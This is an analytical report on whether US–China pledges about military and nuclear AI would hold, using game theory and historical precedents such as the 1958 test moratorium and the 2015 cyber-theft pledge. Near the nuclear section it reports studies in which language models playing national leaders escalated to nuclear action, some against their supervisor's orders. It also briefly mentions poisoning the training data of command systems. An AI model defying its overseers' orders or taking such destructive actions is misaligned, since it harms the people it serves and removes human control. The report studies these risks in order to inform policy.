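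Good outcomes almost always required coordination between players who had strong incentives to compete. Players did agree to slow down and concentrate on safety, but they found it hard to trust each other and often deceived each other. Stealing AI models or the secrets behind them was among the most frequent moves. Several teams often reached the most powerful AI at about the same time. When one bloc was about to win, the other often used military force to stop it from deploying its AI. This fits Katzke and Futerman's argument that a rival would act before a lead became decisive. The facilitators came to think that an agreement had to guarantee the survival of both democratic and non-democratic governments.

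These are recollections rather than counts. The designers built the game partly to raise awareness of catastrophic AI risk, so its rules may make catastrophe more likely than it is. A typical game lasted four or five hours, and players lost nothing by starting a war. Role-playing can reveal moves that a treaty's drafters have overlooked, such as stealing a model from a country that has kept its promise to pause, but it cannot show how often real governments would make them. The facilitators noticed that even Americans struggled to switch from playing a Democratic president to a Republican one, so their portrayals of Chinese leaders probably deserve even less weight.

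AI models are even less like governments, though officials may increasingly ask them for advice. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models, most of them from 2025 or earlier, 1,535 stories about dangerous situations, each structured as a simple game. When a model played against itself, it reached the best joint outcome 61% of the time on average, including 47% in prisoner's dilemmas and 57% in stag hunts. In prisoner's dilemmas, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated 98% of the time and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast 2%. When the researchers removed the stories and left only the payoffs, the models defected in about nine out of ten prisoner's dilemmas. A trusted mediator who privately recommended a move to each side raised the rate of good outcomes by 31 percentage points, more than any of the other four remedies tested. Claude Opus 4.5 did worse in stag hunts, at 70%, than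 in prisoner's dilemmas, even though cooperating when the other side cooperates is the selfish choice only in a stag hunt. Its choices probably depend more on how it interprets the story than on what either side would gain by cheating.

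## What happened to earlier pledges that nobody verified?

Rival governments have mostly kept the unverified pledges that neither had much reason to break. Being able to see a breach has helped less than the theory of repeated games suggests. The table covers six well-known pledges that the United States made with the Soviet Union or China, sometimes with other countries as well.

| Pledge | Probable game | Gain from cheating | When a breach would show | Outcome |
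|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear testing moratorium, 1958–61 | Stag hunt, later deadlock | Better warheads | Within days, except for small underground tests | Held for almost three years |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Close to harmony | Very small | At once | Largely held |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Harmony, but only for the United States | A secret weapon | Perhaps never | The Soviet Union broke it |
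| Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991 | Close to harmony | Small at first, later larger for Russia | Perhaps never | Largely carried out |
| US–China air and sea rules, 2014 | Chicken, at least for China | Pressure on American patrols | At once | Frequent breaches |
| Obama–Xi cyber pledge, 2015 | China gains by cheating unless punished | Business secrets | After months or years | Fewer intrusions, but some theft continued |

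### The testing moratorium

In the autumn of 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a permanent ban. They signed no agreement to stop and admitted no inspectors. The Soviet Union tested two more bombs in early November, but the United States did not resume testing, and the Soviet Union then stopped too. A country that cheated could have improved its warheads while its rivals were not testing theirs. Fallout or seismic waves would have revealed a large test, but a small one deep underground might have gone undetected.

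The economist Thomas Schelling wrote about the nuclear testing moratorium in 1960, while it still held, in an essay reprinted as *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (2005). Both sides were giving up new technology, and each would probably resume testing if the other did. Schelling thought the expectation that the other side would respond in kind was the main thing that held any arms control agreement together, signed or unsigned. The moratorium could therefore have been either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma in which the threat of retaliation kept both sides from testing.

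Schelling proposed that rivals could often do without a treaty. One government would restrain itself and let the other know that it would keep doing so only if it saw comparable restraint in return. This requires no trust, but the limits must be clear, because the two sides have no text to consult when somebody's behaviour is ambiguous. He expected such limits to last longest when they were simple and complete, like a halt to all bomb tests, which both sides can recognise. If each side chose which sizes of bomb to stop testing, their limits would be unlikely to match.

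He also thought that information alone could slow an arms race. Suppose each side feels safe as long as the other has no more than twice as many missiles. If both know the true numbers, they can stop at a modest level, but if they have to guess, each may keep building to be sure.

Schelling asked who could say that the moratorium would not last, and it continued for about another year. President Eisenhower had already announced in December 1959 that the United States was free to test again but would give notice first. France, which had not pledged to stop testing, tested its first bomb in February 1960. At the end of August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev announced that his country would resume testing. It exploded dozens of bombs that autumn, including the largest ever.

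The United States could detect the Soviet tests without inspectors. It tested underground within two weeks, although it was not ready to test in the atmosphere until April 1962. The threat of such quick retaliation should have deterred the Soviet Union unless its leaders preferred a world in which both sides tested. By 1961 they probably did, since they were behind in long-range missiles and wanted to test bigger warheads. They had also prepared in secret, which gave them a head start of several months.

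### Concessions that invite a response

In October 1961, a few weeks after the Soviet tests began, the psychologist Charles Osgood recommended more unilateral restraint. He wanted governments to take peaceful steps that the other side could copy, according to *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit* (1961), a report of his advice to a student peace group. For example, the United States might withdraw from some foreign bases, or let its early-warning system work in both directions so that Moscow could see no American attack was coming.

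Osgood called his method GRIT, for "graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction". A government announces a small concession, carries it out on schedule and invites a response without demanding a particular one. If the rival responds, the next concession can be larger. Each step had to be small and reversible enough not to endanger American security, according to an article from Harvard's Belfer Center. *Unilateral Initiatives* reports that supporters admitted such steps were risky but thought that continuing the arms race was more dangerous.

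Once both sides are defecting, tit-for-tat cannot start this process unless one of them complies first. In the repeated grid example, a government that stops searching alone for a year gets 0 instead of 1. If the other side then stops for good, each gains 2 a year from the next year on, which is worth 18 today with a discount factor of 0.9. If the first government can go back to searching when it gets no response, stopping is worthwhile if the chance of a response is above 1/18, or about 6%. If a year of complying alone were worth −7 instead of 0, the chance would have to be above 8/18, or about 44%. Starting with small steps makes sense because it limits the loss from complying first.

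President Kennedy knew Osgood's book on the subject, according to the Belfer Center. In June 1963 he announced that the United States would not be the first to resume nuclear testing in the atmosphere. Within two months, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had signed the treaty banning such tests.

The boldest unverified pledges came in 1991. On 27 September, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove short-range nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. Eight days later the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, made similar promises, and Boris Yeltsin later repeated and extended them for Russia. These pledges included no inspections, unlike the START treaty on long-range weapons, which took nine years to negotiate and came with detailed inspections.

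Both governments had their own reasons to act. The American weapons were meant to stop a Soviet invasion of West Germany, but by then Germany had reunified and the Soviet alliance had dissolved. After a failed coup in Moscow in August, Bush also worried about who would control the Soviet warheads. Gorbachev had reason to withdraw them from republics that were about to break away. This was close to harmony, and both sides withdrew thousands of warheads.

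The payoffs changed as Russia's army weakened during the 1990s and short-range nuclear weapons became more valuable to it. American officials later complained that Russia had kept some ground-launched warheads it had promised to destroy. Warheads are small and sit in guarded bunkers, so outsiders could not verify the claim. In 2018 the Pentagon proposed a new nuclear-armed cruise missile for the navy, partly in response to the Russian weapons.

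### Rules for ships and aircraft

Schelling noticed that American and Soviet bombers already seemed to follow unwritten traffic rules. In the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, the two governments wrote some down for ships and the aircraft that flew near them. Their crews had been shadowing each other at close range, pointing guns at each other and sometimes colliding. Each government promised that its ships would keep clear of the other's formations, would not simulate attacks and would signal their intentions.

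A captain who broke these rules might drive off a ship that was spying on him, but the other crew would see what he had done, and he risked a collision between vessels that could be carrying nuclear weapons. Dangerous incidents became less common, and naval officers from both sides met regularly to discuss complaints in private. Like forgiveness in a repeated game, these meetings could keep one captain's recklessness from setting off a round of retaliation. The agreement worked less well when the two sides disagreed about who had a right to be in an area. In 1988, two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in waters off Crimea that the Soviet Union claimed.

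The United States and China adopted similar rules for ships in November 2014. In 2015 they added an annex on encounters between aircraft, which the White House announced in *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015). Both knew the danger from 2001, when a Chinese fighter hit an American surveillance plane near the island of Hainan and the Chinese pilot died.

The results were much worse than those of the 1972 agreement. In 2018 a Chinese destroyer came within about 45 yards of the American destroyer *Decatur* in the South China Sea. In October 2023 the Pentagon said that Chinese aircraft had made more than 180 risky intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. American officials reported fewer after Biden and Xi met that November. These are American counts, and China blames the encounters on American patrols near its coast.

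That complaint explains why the rules were weak. Beijing wants the patrols to stop, and close passes discourage them because they are dangerous. If Chinese pilots always kept their distance, Beijing would lose that source of pressure. The encounter is therefore closer to a game of chicken than to a harmony game. Being seen doesn't deter the pilots either, because they want the other crew to notice.

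### The ban on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. It does not provide for routine inspections. A country that suspects another of violating the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

President Nixon renounced American biological weapons in 1969, before any other country had promised to do so. His advisers thought the weapons were unreliable in battle and unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons. They also feared that further American research would show poorer countries a cheap way to kill on a huge scale. The United States therefore had an interest in restraint whatever the Soviet Union did.

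Soviet leaders evidently judged their incentives differently, and they expanded their biological weapons programme soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. The programme came to employ tens of thousands of people, and much of it was hidden behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected the cause, but Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989. Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

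If the lag was the 17 years from 1972 to 1989, and the annual discount factor was 0.9, the threat of retaliation could have deterred Moscow only if retaliation would have harmed it at least five times as much each year as cheating benefited it. But the United States did not rebuild its biological arsenal even after it suspected Soviet cheating. Because its restraint was unconditional, the United States kept its pledge but could not credibly threaten to retaliate in kind.

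Suspicion may also have played a part. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too. Inspections of American laboratories might have corrected that belief, but they might not have changed Soviet policy.

### The 2015 pledge on commercial cyber theft

The closest precedent for the AI pledges of 2024 to 2026 is a promise that Barack Obama and Xi Jinping made in Washington on 25 September 2015. According to the White House, they agreed that neither government would steal business secrets through computer networks, or knowingly support such theft, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The promise did not prohibit spying for national security. The two governments also agreed to set up a hotline and hold ministerial talks twice a year.

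The promise required Washington to give up almost nothing, since Obama maintained that the United States did not steal secrets for its companies. China had much more to give up. *A New Old Threat*, a 2018 Council on Foreign Relations paper by Segal and Laskai, reports that an independent commission had estimated America's annual loss from stolen intellectual property at more than $300 billion and blamed China for 50% to 80% of the theft. Such losses are hard to measure, but Chinese companies clearly benefited. China would therefore gain from stealing no matter what the United States did, and the United States could not usefully retaliate by stealing in return.

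The United States could threaten China in other ways. In May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five Chinese army officers for stealing from American companies, including Westinghouse and U.S. Steel. In April 2015 Obama authorised sanctions on people and companies involved in serious cyberattacks, including the theft of trade secrets. That summer, newspapers reported that he was preparing to use them against China. Beijing sent a senior Communist Party official, Meng Jianzhu, to negotiate before the threat could spoil Xi's visit. According to the White House's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Obama told reporters that the question now was "are words followed by actions?" and kept the option of sanctions for past as well as future theft.

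The pledge depended more on China's belief that the United States would impose sanctions than on quick detection. Suppose the theft was worth 2 units a year to China and sanctions would cost it 4 units a year. With a discount factor of 0.9, China would do better to stop stealing if sanctions were certain to follow within six years. But if Chinese leaders thought the United States was less than 50% likely to ever impose sanctions, China would do better to keep stealing, even if any sanctions would come immediately.

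#### How far did the hacking fall?

The best public data come from the American security company FireEye, which studied 72 groups it believed were based in China or working for Chinese interests. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) counts 262 successful break-ins since early 2013, of which 182 affected American organisations. The number of active break-ins per month fell from 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016, by Segal and Laskai's reading of the data. It passed 70 in April 2014, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). In June 2016, security executives and government advisers thought China seemed to be keeping its word, according to a Reuters report carried by Fortune, *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016).

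The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi spoke, so the pledge deserves less credit for it. FireEye did see a further drop just before Xi's visit, but China may have arranged that drop to avoid bad publicity. FireEye could also see only the networks it had access to, mostly its customers'.

Thirteen groups still broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. One of them collected files about navigation software at an American technology company, apparently to copy them. Both an air force and a commercial rival could use navigation software, and FireEye could not tell which would receive it. Whether a theft broke the pledge depended on the thief's intent, which network sensors cannot detect.

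#### Why did it fall?

One explanation for the decline in hacking is that Xi was reorganising the army. He had centralised its cyber operations and was punishing officers who used state resources for their own purposes, which could include hacking for a company on the side. This fits the early start of the decline. It also fits FireEye's finding that different groups changed in different ways, whereas a single order to keep the pledge should have produced a coordinated shift. One group, for example, kept breaking into chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States with the same tools from mid-2014 to June 2016.

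Alternatively, the hackers may have become harder to catch, in which case FireEye's numbers would have fallen even if China stole as much as before. A commentary from the Council on Foreign Relations said that much of the work had passed from the army to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, whose attacks were more targeted and more skilful. It argued that the harm done was a better measure than the number of attacks. Segal and Laskai suggest that Beijing may have planned this transfer anyway and used the pledge to win diplomatic credit for it.

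The third explanation is American pressure. The decline began around the time of the May 2014 indictments, and some Obama officials regarded it as proof that their approach had worked, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks*. The rush to negotiate in 2015 also suggests that Beijing took the threat of sanctions seriously. But the army reforms were under way at the same time, so the timing doesn't show how much of the decline was due to American pressure and how much to the reforms.

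All three probably contributed, and FireEye concluded that the reforms and the pressure did. The promise probably did less than any of them, but it gave Beijing a way to avoid sanctions without admitting guilt. China later made similar promises to Britain, Canada and Australia.

#### The return of the thefts

In November 2017, the Justice Department charged three employees of Boyusec, a Chinese security company, with hacking Siemens, Moody's Analytics and the navigation company Trimble. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Foreign Economic Espionage in Cyberspace* (2018) dates the hacking from 2011 to May 2017, so it continued for about 20 months after the pledge. Prosecutors did not accuse the Chinese government in the indictment, and the government had promised only that it would not steal or knowingly support theft. Xi had told Obama that he could not guarantee the behavior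 of every one of China's 1.3 billion people.

By June 2018, Chinese state hackers were becoming visible on American networks again, according to McClatchy's *China ramps up hacking of U.S. high-tech companies* (2018). That November, Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement. In December, the Justice Department charged two more Chinese hackers and this time linked them to the Ministry of State Security.

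Even so, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center found in 2018 that Chinese activity was still lower than before the pledge. Most of the operations the center knew of against private industry targeted defence contractors, or technology companies whose products governments use. China could describe many of these operations as ordinary espionage.

Segal and Laskai give the trade war as one reason for the renewed theft. The Trump administration was imposing tariffs and blocking Chinese technology companies, so Beijing may have seen little left to gain from good behaviour. In the example above, a penalty of 4 no longer deters theft worth 2 if China faces the penalty whether or not it steals. But the trade war cannot be the whole explanation, because some of the hacking happened in 2016 and 2017, before the tariffs. At the end of 2018, Segal and Laskai were still urging Washington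 to impose sanctions on the companies that benefited from the theft.

The dialogue did not preserve the pledge either. Ministers met three times under Obama and once under Trump, in a new format in October 2017, and then the meetings lapsed.

### How well does the theory fit?

The theory explains the 1991 initiatives and the 1972 naval rules fairly well, and it would have predicted trouble for a biological weapons ban that one side wanted to break and nobody could verify. It is worse at explaining the testing moratorium and the 2014 rules, where breaches were obvious and the other side could respond. The formulas for repeated games assume that a cheat wants to hide, but Khrushchev announced his breach, and Chinese pilots committed theirs in full view of American crews.

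The formulas also treat the payoffs as fixed. Within three years, Soviet leaders seem to have gone from wanting a mutual halt to wanting to test. Russia's short-range weapons became more useful to it after it had promised to give up many of them. A pledge that enforces itself when leaders make it may not do so five years later, and the formulas don't predict the change.

Treating each government as a single player is another weakness. FireEye doubted that Beijing directed all 72 groups to the same degree, because they included soldiers, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals. Xi may have had to bring China's hackers under control before he could keep a promise about them.

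A wider survey, *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023), supports the theory's emphasis on retaliation. It reviewed attempts to limit weapons since the nineteenth century and found that legal status seemed to matter little. Countries broke binding treaties, as with poison gas in the First World War, while the United States and the Soviet Union showed restraint over anti-satellite weapons without a formal agreement. Countries held back mainly because they feared the other side would respond in kind. The paper cites James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, in which a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other.

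Such retaliation can also follow an accident. Britain and Germany at first avoided bombing each other's cities in the Second World War. In August 1940, German bombers strayed off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler ordered the Blitz. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that rules that forces can easily break by accident are harder to keep, and that complete bans work better in wartime than rules with exceptions.

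### Famous cases are a biased sample

Six famous cases cannot show how often unverified pledges hold. Historians write about promises that end a crisis or collapse in a scandal, and pay less attention to those that quietly work or lapse. Undetected cheating distorts the record further, because a broken pledge looks like a success until somebody finds out. If Pasechnik had not defected, the ban on biological weapons might have a much better reputation. Even now, Lamberth and Scharre count the ban among the successes without mentioning the Soviet programme.

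Governments also choose which promises to make. Lamberth and Scharre find that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that aren't especially valuable, and that it is uncommon when countries are competing to build weapons. Many of the pledges that held may have required little beyond what governments were already willing to do. A high rate of compliance with those pledges would therefore be weak evidence that governments would keep a pledge to give up something both sides badly want.

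Morrow's study avoids some of these problems because it covers many wars, including obscure ones. But countries at war have already lost most of the benefits of good relations, so they may retaliate more readily than the United States and China would in peacetime.

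## Do the pledges on human control of nuclear and military AI enforce themselves?

A government that let a machine decide to launch its nuclear weapons would endanger its own people, so self-interest is largely enough to make both countries keep their 2024 promise to leave that decision to humans. The November 2026 understanding on major military operations is harder to keep, because forces that wait for a human decision can lose to forces that don't. A third pledge, to stay out of each other's nuclear command systems, has so far only been proposed.

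### The decision to launch

In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve far more, so he reported the warning as a false alarm. He was right, because the sensors had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds. A machine with the authority to launch might have started a war that destroyed the Soviet Union.

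An automatic launch system makes a country safer only if it prevents more first strikes than the number of accidental wars it causes. Suppose a government sees a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that its rival will try to destroy its leaders and missiles in a surprise attack, and thinks a system that retaliates automatically would halve that chance. The system would then make the country safer only if it started a war by mistake less than once in 2,000 years on average. Nobody could show that a system was that reliable, because there has never been a real missile attack of this kind to test it on.

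A state still does better to keep human control if its rival has already automated its own launch. A second machine would add a second source of accidents, and each machine might respond to the other's mistakes. R therefore exceeds T and S exceeds P, as a harmony game requires.

Experiments with language models give another reason for caution. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which five models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. In a 2025 study of twelve newer models, some launched nuclear strikes in defiance of their supervisor's orders. Today's models are far more capable, but a government would take a huge risk by assuming they are also safer.

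Official policy in both countries fits this analysis. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In October 2024 the Biden administration prohibited using AI to bypass existing launch procedures, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said in a November 2025 white paper that humans must bear ultimate responsibility and that all relevant weapons systems must be under human control. But China has released little official information about its nuclear command, as SIPRI's *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* notes, so outsiders know less about its procedures than about its principles.

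China had resisted a public declaration until the Lima meeting. It had been avoiding nuclear arms talks in general, which is a simpler explanation than a wish to keep the option of automating. Chinese analysts put little trust in AI for nuclear command, according to *China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan, 2026). They worry about errors that nobody can predict or explain, and about an enemy contaminating the training data so that the system misidentifies what it sees.

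### The case for automatic retaliation

A state that expects to lose its leaders in the first minutes of a war has a reason to automate retaliation anyway. In the 1980s, Soviet leaders feared that American missiles could destroy Moscow before anyone there could order a response, so their engineers built a system called Perimeter. Leaders could switch it on in a crisis. If it then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and had lost contact with the high command, it would pass the authority to launch to a few officers in a deep bunker. The Soviet Union considered a version without the officers but apparently rejected it.

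A government could have a reason to break the 2024 pledge secretly, even though automatic retaliation can deter a rival only if the rival knows about it. Moscow kept its Perimeter system secret, and one explanation is that the system reassured the Soviet leaders themselves. If they were confident that retaliation would follow their deaths, they could wait for better information after an ambiguous warning instead of launching at once. A government could get the same reassurance today without its rival finding out for years. It could even claim to have kept the pledge, because a human would have decided to switch the system on.

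China has more reason than the United States to fear a first strike, because its arsenal is smaller. According to Yuan, Chinese analysts expect AI to help the United States find China's land- and sea-based launchers and target them with precision weapons. In its 2025 white paper, China also objects to Golden Dome, the planned American missile defence system, which might intercept any surviving missiles that China launched in response.

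In the earlier example, automation was not worth the risk because a first strike was unlikely. If leaders in a crisis believed there was a 10% chance of a first strike within a week, and still thought automatic retaliation would halve it, they would accept up to a 5% risk of an accidental launch. Harmony therefore lasts only as long as leaders are confident that enough of their weapons would survive. The pledge does not limit the surveillance and precision weapons that threaten that confidence.

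China has safer ways to protect its deterrent. Yuan points out that nuclear powers mostly rely on hardening, concealment and spare systems, and China is also adding missiles. *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* (Liang, 2026) reports that American intelligence believes a third of the silos at China's new bases contain intercontinental missiles. But silos are fixed targets, so a government might want to launch the missiles in them before enemy warheads arrive. The Pentagon thinks China is moving towards such a policy, although China promises never to use nuclear weapons first. Under that policy, Chinese leaders would have only minutes to decide and would probably depend more on AI advice.

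### When AI only advises

The 2024 statement still allows AI to detect an attack and recommend a response. If a warning system never missed an attack and gave a false alarm on only one day in 1,000, but real attacks came on one day in a million, only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real. A leader who had heard that the system was 99.9% accurate might still treat an alarm as near proof and, with ten minutes to decide, approve a launch because of it.

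Sun Chenghao, a Chinese scholar replying to Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, warned that humans do little more than give formal approval in many military AI systems. He wants governments to be able to show that human control is real.

Advisory AI offers an advantage, so both militaries want it. The Pentagon's plan for joint command uses AI to organise and analyse incoming information, and one of its five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command, according to Fujimoto and Benz. China's army hopes AI will help it decide faster. Yuan writes that the major nuclear powers are pursuing AI for nuclear command on the assumption that the others are too. A limit on advisory AI would therefore be a stag hunt at best, and a prisoner's dilemma if each side gains from faster decisions whatever the other does.

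### Major military operations

Bessent gave a third version of the understanding in his November interview, saying that no major military operation should be "launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne. Under that wording, a general who orders an attack and then leaves thousands of drones to choose their own targets for a month has kept the promise. This version is close to harmony because neither government wants software to start a war on its own, but it forbids almost nothing that either military is likely to want to do.

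A broader reading would require a human to approve each important strike during the operation. Suppose two drone units are equally good, and count a won fight as 1. If both wait for human approval, each wins half the time, so R = 0.5. If only one removes the approval step, it reacts first and wins 90% of fights, but it also hits some wrong targets, which lowers its average payoff by e per fight. Its payoff is then T = 0.9 − e, and the other side's is S = 0.1. If both remove the step, each again wins half the time but also hits wrong targets, so P = 0.5 − e. As long as e is below 0.4, each side gains by removing human approval whatever the other does, and the broader pledge is a prisoner's dilemma.

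Besides acting faster, a drone that doesn't need its operator's approval can keep working when an enemy jams the radio link between them.

The harm from a mistake depends on the situation. In the middle of a war, commanders may think that a few bad strikes matter less than losing the battle. In peacetime, a mistaken shot at a foreign warship could start a war, which puts e far above 0.4 and makes restraint the better choice. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who also replied to Sisson, suggested a pledge for routine encounters, such as when one side's fighters intercept the other's aircraft, under which a human would have to authorise any use of weapons. Beijing may want its pilots to frighten American crews, but it is unlikely to want software to decide when to shoot at them.

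#### What counts as major?

The two governments could disagree in good faith about what the understanding requires. American warships carry Phalanx guns, which can shoot down an incoming missile automatically because a crew would have only seconds to respond. Washington is unlikely to call such a shot a major military action, even on the first day of a war. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which need not mean a human decision for each shot. At United Nations talks, China has proposed a definition of unacceptable autonomous weapons that covers only those that nobody can switch off. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

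Recent behaviour suggests that both militaries want to avoid limits on how they can use AI. *Could military AI use be on the agenda* (Wang, 2026) reports that the United States used AI more extensively in its 2026 war with Iran than any military had in an earlier war. Its Maven system analysed data from many sources and recommended operations. Dawn's *China warns US AI military use can create 'Terminator' world* reports that the Pentagon also blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous lethal warfare. This suggests that the Pentagon objected to a supplier ruling out AI that kills without human approval, though it doesn't show that American forces were using AI that way.

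China's army is developing robot dogs that run on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as well as uncrewed vehicles for land, air and sea. The Irregular Warfare Center cites a SIPRI analysis that found that China was working on autonomous systems for surveillance and strike, and on language models that evaluate threats. In February 2026, the United States and China both declined to join an international declaration on military AI, according to a Reuters report that Yuan cites.

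Chinese officials speak in favour of restraint. In March 2026, Jiang Bin, a defence ministry spokesperson, warned against "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death", according to TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*. But he was criticising American operations, and a country that is behind has good reason to want limits on the one ahead. The 2025 white paper says China will not join an AI arms race but will modernise its forces in line with global military trends. If American forces remove human approval, the modernisation pledge gives China a reason to do the same.

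#### Why nobody would see a breach

During the Cold War, inspectors distinguished a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from a permitted one that looked the same from outside, the SS-25, by measuring the neutrons that the warheads gave off. Fujimoto and Benz point out that AI has no comparable physical signature. A drone that waits for permission looks the same as one that doesn't, and an update could make the first drone stop waiting an hour after an inspector left.

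Kahl adds that the same AI software may be on both civilian and military networks, so inspectors would have to search both. Inspections thorough enough to build confidence could also expose weaknesses to a rival's spies, which gives even an honest government a reason to refuse them.

A breach might be detected only during a war, for instance if a swarm reacted faster than any human could. The other side could then stop requiring human approval for its own weapons, but only if it had already written and tested the software. Both sides therefore have reason to prepare for full autonomy in peacetime, and the understanding doesn't forbid such preparation. If the first battle decided the war, retaliation would come too late.

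### Staying out of nuclear command systems

Kahl also proposed that the two governments supplement the 2024 statement with a pledge not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command, control and communications. These are the sensors, computers and links through which leaders learn of an attack and send orders. According to Yuan, China has asked for a similar agreement, under which neither country would use AI-enabled weapons against the other's strategic assets.

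A government with secret access to a rival's nuclear command systems might be able to block a launch order in a war, or at least learn that one was coming. AI agents that find unknown software flaws could make that access easier to get. But a victim that discovered an intruder could not tell whether the intruder meant to listen or to disable the missiles. The victim might respond by giving launch authority to junior officers or to a machine, or by firing early in a crisis. A careless intruder could also set off a false warning, and the victim would probably respond against the intruder's own country.

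Suppose a government puts the chance of nuclear war at 0.5% a year and thinks that access to its rival's systems would prevent a tenth of the damage. That access is worth as much as avoiding a 0.05% yearly chance of nuclear war, so the government should stay out if access adds more than that to the risk of an accidental nuclear war. If intrusion by the rival doubles the chance of war to 1%, access becomes twice as valuable and is worth an added accident risk of up to 0.1%.

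| Accident risk added by each side's access, per year | Game |
|---|---|
| Below 0.05% | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.05% to 0.1% | Stag hunt |
| Above 0.1% | Harmony |

Nobody knows how large the risk is, and the agencies that would carry out the intrusion have an incentive to think it small. A government that expected access to prevent 90% of the damage would tolerate nine times as much risk. The United States is more likely to expect that much, because China has fewer weapons to stop. Mutual fear of accidental war therefore probably outweighs the military value of access for Beijing. Whether it does for Washington depends on how much the president trusts the hackers' promises.

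Besides launching cyberattacks, a country might be tempted to strike satellites and command systems, some of which serve both nuclear and conventional forces. Chinese strategists have weighed the benefits and risks of striking such American satellites early in a war over Taiwan. The attacker might want only to blind ships and aircraft, but the victim could mistake the strike for the start of a nuclear attack. Sun thinks it is often technically infeasible to separate nuclear from conventional systems, so the two sides would at least need a list of off-limits targets. That would require nuclear talks, and the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* criticizes the Trump administration for not engaging constructively with China on nuclear matters since the last American-Russian arms treaty expired in February 2026.

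A victim usually can't tell whether an intruder used AI, so Kahl's wording would also be easier to apply if it covered interference by any means. A ban on all intrusion, including spying, would be clearer still, but both governments would probably refuse to give up the intelligence they get from spying.

Each side can also act alone to reduce the other's temptation to cheat. Better defences make an intrusion less likely to succeed, so there is less to gain from attempting one. The Pentagon's plan to connect nuclear command to a larger network may have the opposite effect.

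### Which pledge is strongest?

The table ranks the three pledges from strongest to weakest, and uses the broader reading of the November understanding.

| Pledge | Gain from cheating | When a breach would show | Interest in restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans decide on nuclear use | Usually negative | Perhaps never | Both sides, unless one fears a first strike |
| No interference with nuclear command | Uncertain, possibly large in a war | After months or years, if ever | Both sides, if they think accidents likely enough |
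| Humans approve strikes in major operations | Large in a war | Perhaps not until a war | Mainly in peacetime encounters |

All three breaches are hard to detect, so the ranking of the pledges depends almost entirely on what a country would gain by cheating. Automatic launch is so dangerous that leaders can hardly ignore the risk, and they have safer ways to protect their deterrent. Interfering with nuclear command is similarly dangerous, but it offers an advantage that those safer methods don't. Removing human approval from ordinary strikes promises a quick battlefield advantage, and many of the resulting mistakes would harm other people.

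The top two pledges also depend on each other. A government that suspects intruders in its command system has more reason to automate retaliation, so a breach of the non-interference pledge could undermine the pledge on human control. The two governments would probably strengthen human control more by protecting each side's confidence in its own command system than by trying to inspect launch software.

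## Which pledges on dangerous capabilities and safety research does self-interest support?

Both governments have selfish reasons to test their own AI models, protect them from theft and keep the most dangerous ones away from terrorists. They have little reason to stop stealing each other's models, and Chinese companies have a commercial reason to keep giving their own models away. The table applies the three tests to five narrow pledges.

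| Pledge | Gain from cheating | When a breach would show | Interest in restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep dangerous models from non-state actors | Small for a government | Within days, if the model is public | Both sides, if the other's models are not freely available |
| Withhold the weights of dangerous models | Large for Chinese companies | The same day | Only if a government fears attacks on its own country |
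| Guard weights against theft | None for the owner, large for a thief | Perhaps never | Both sides to guard, neither to stop stealing |
| Test models and share test methods | Small, unless a test teaches the capability | Hard to tell what a side holds back | Both sides to test, and often to share |
| Publish alignment research | Depends on how far it raises capability | Hard to tell what a side holds back | Both sides, if they fear a rival's accident more than its victory |

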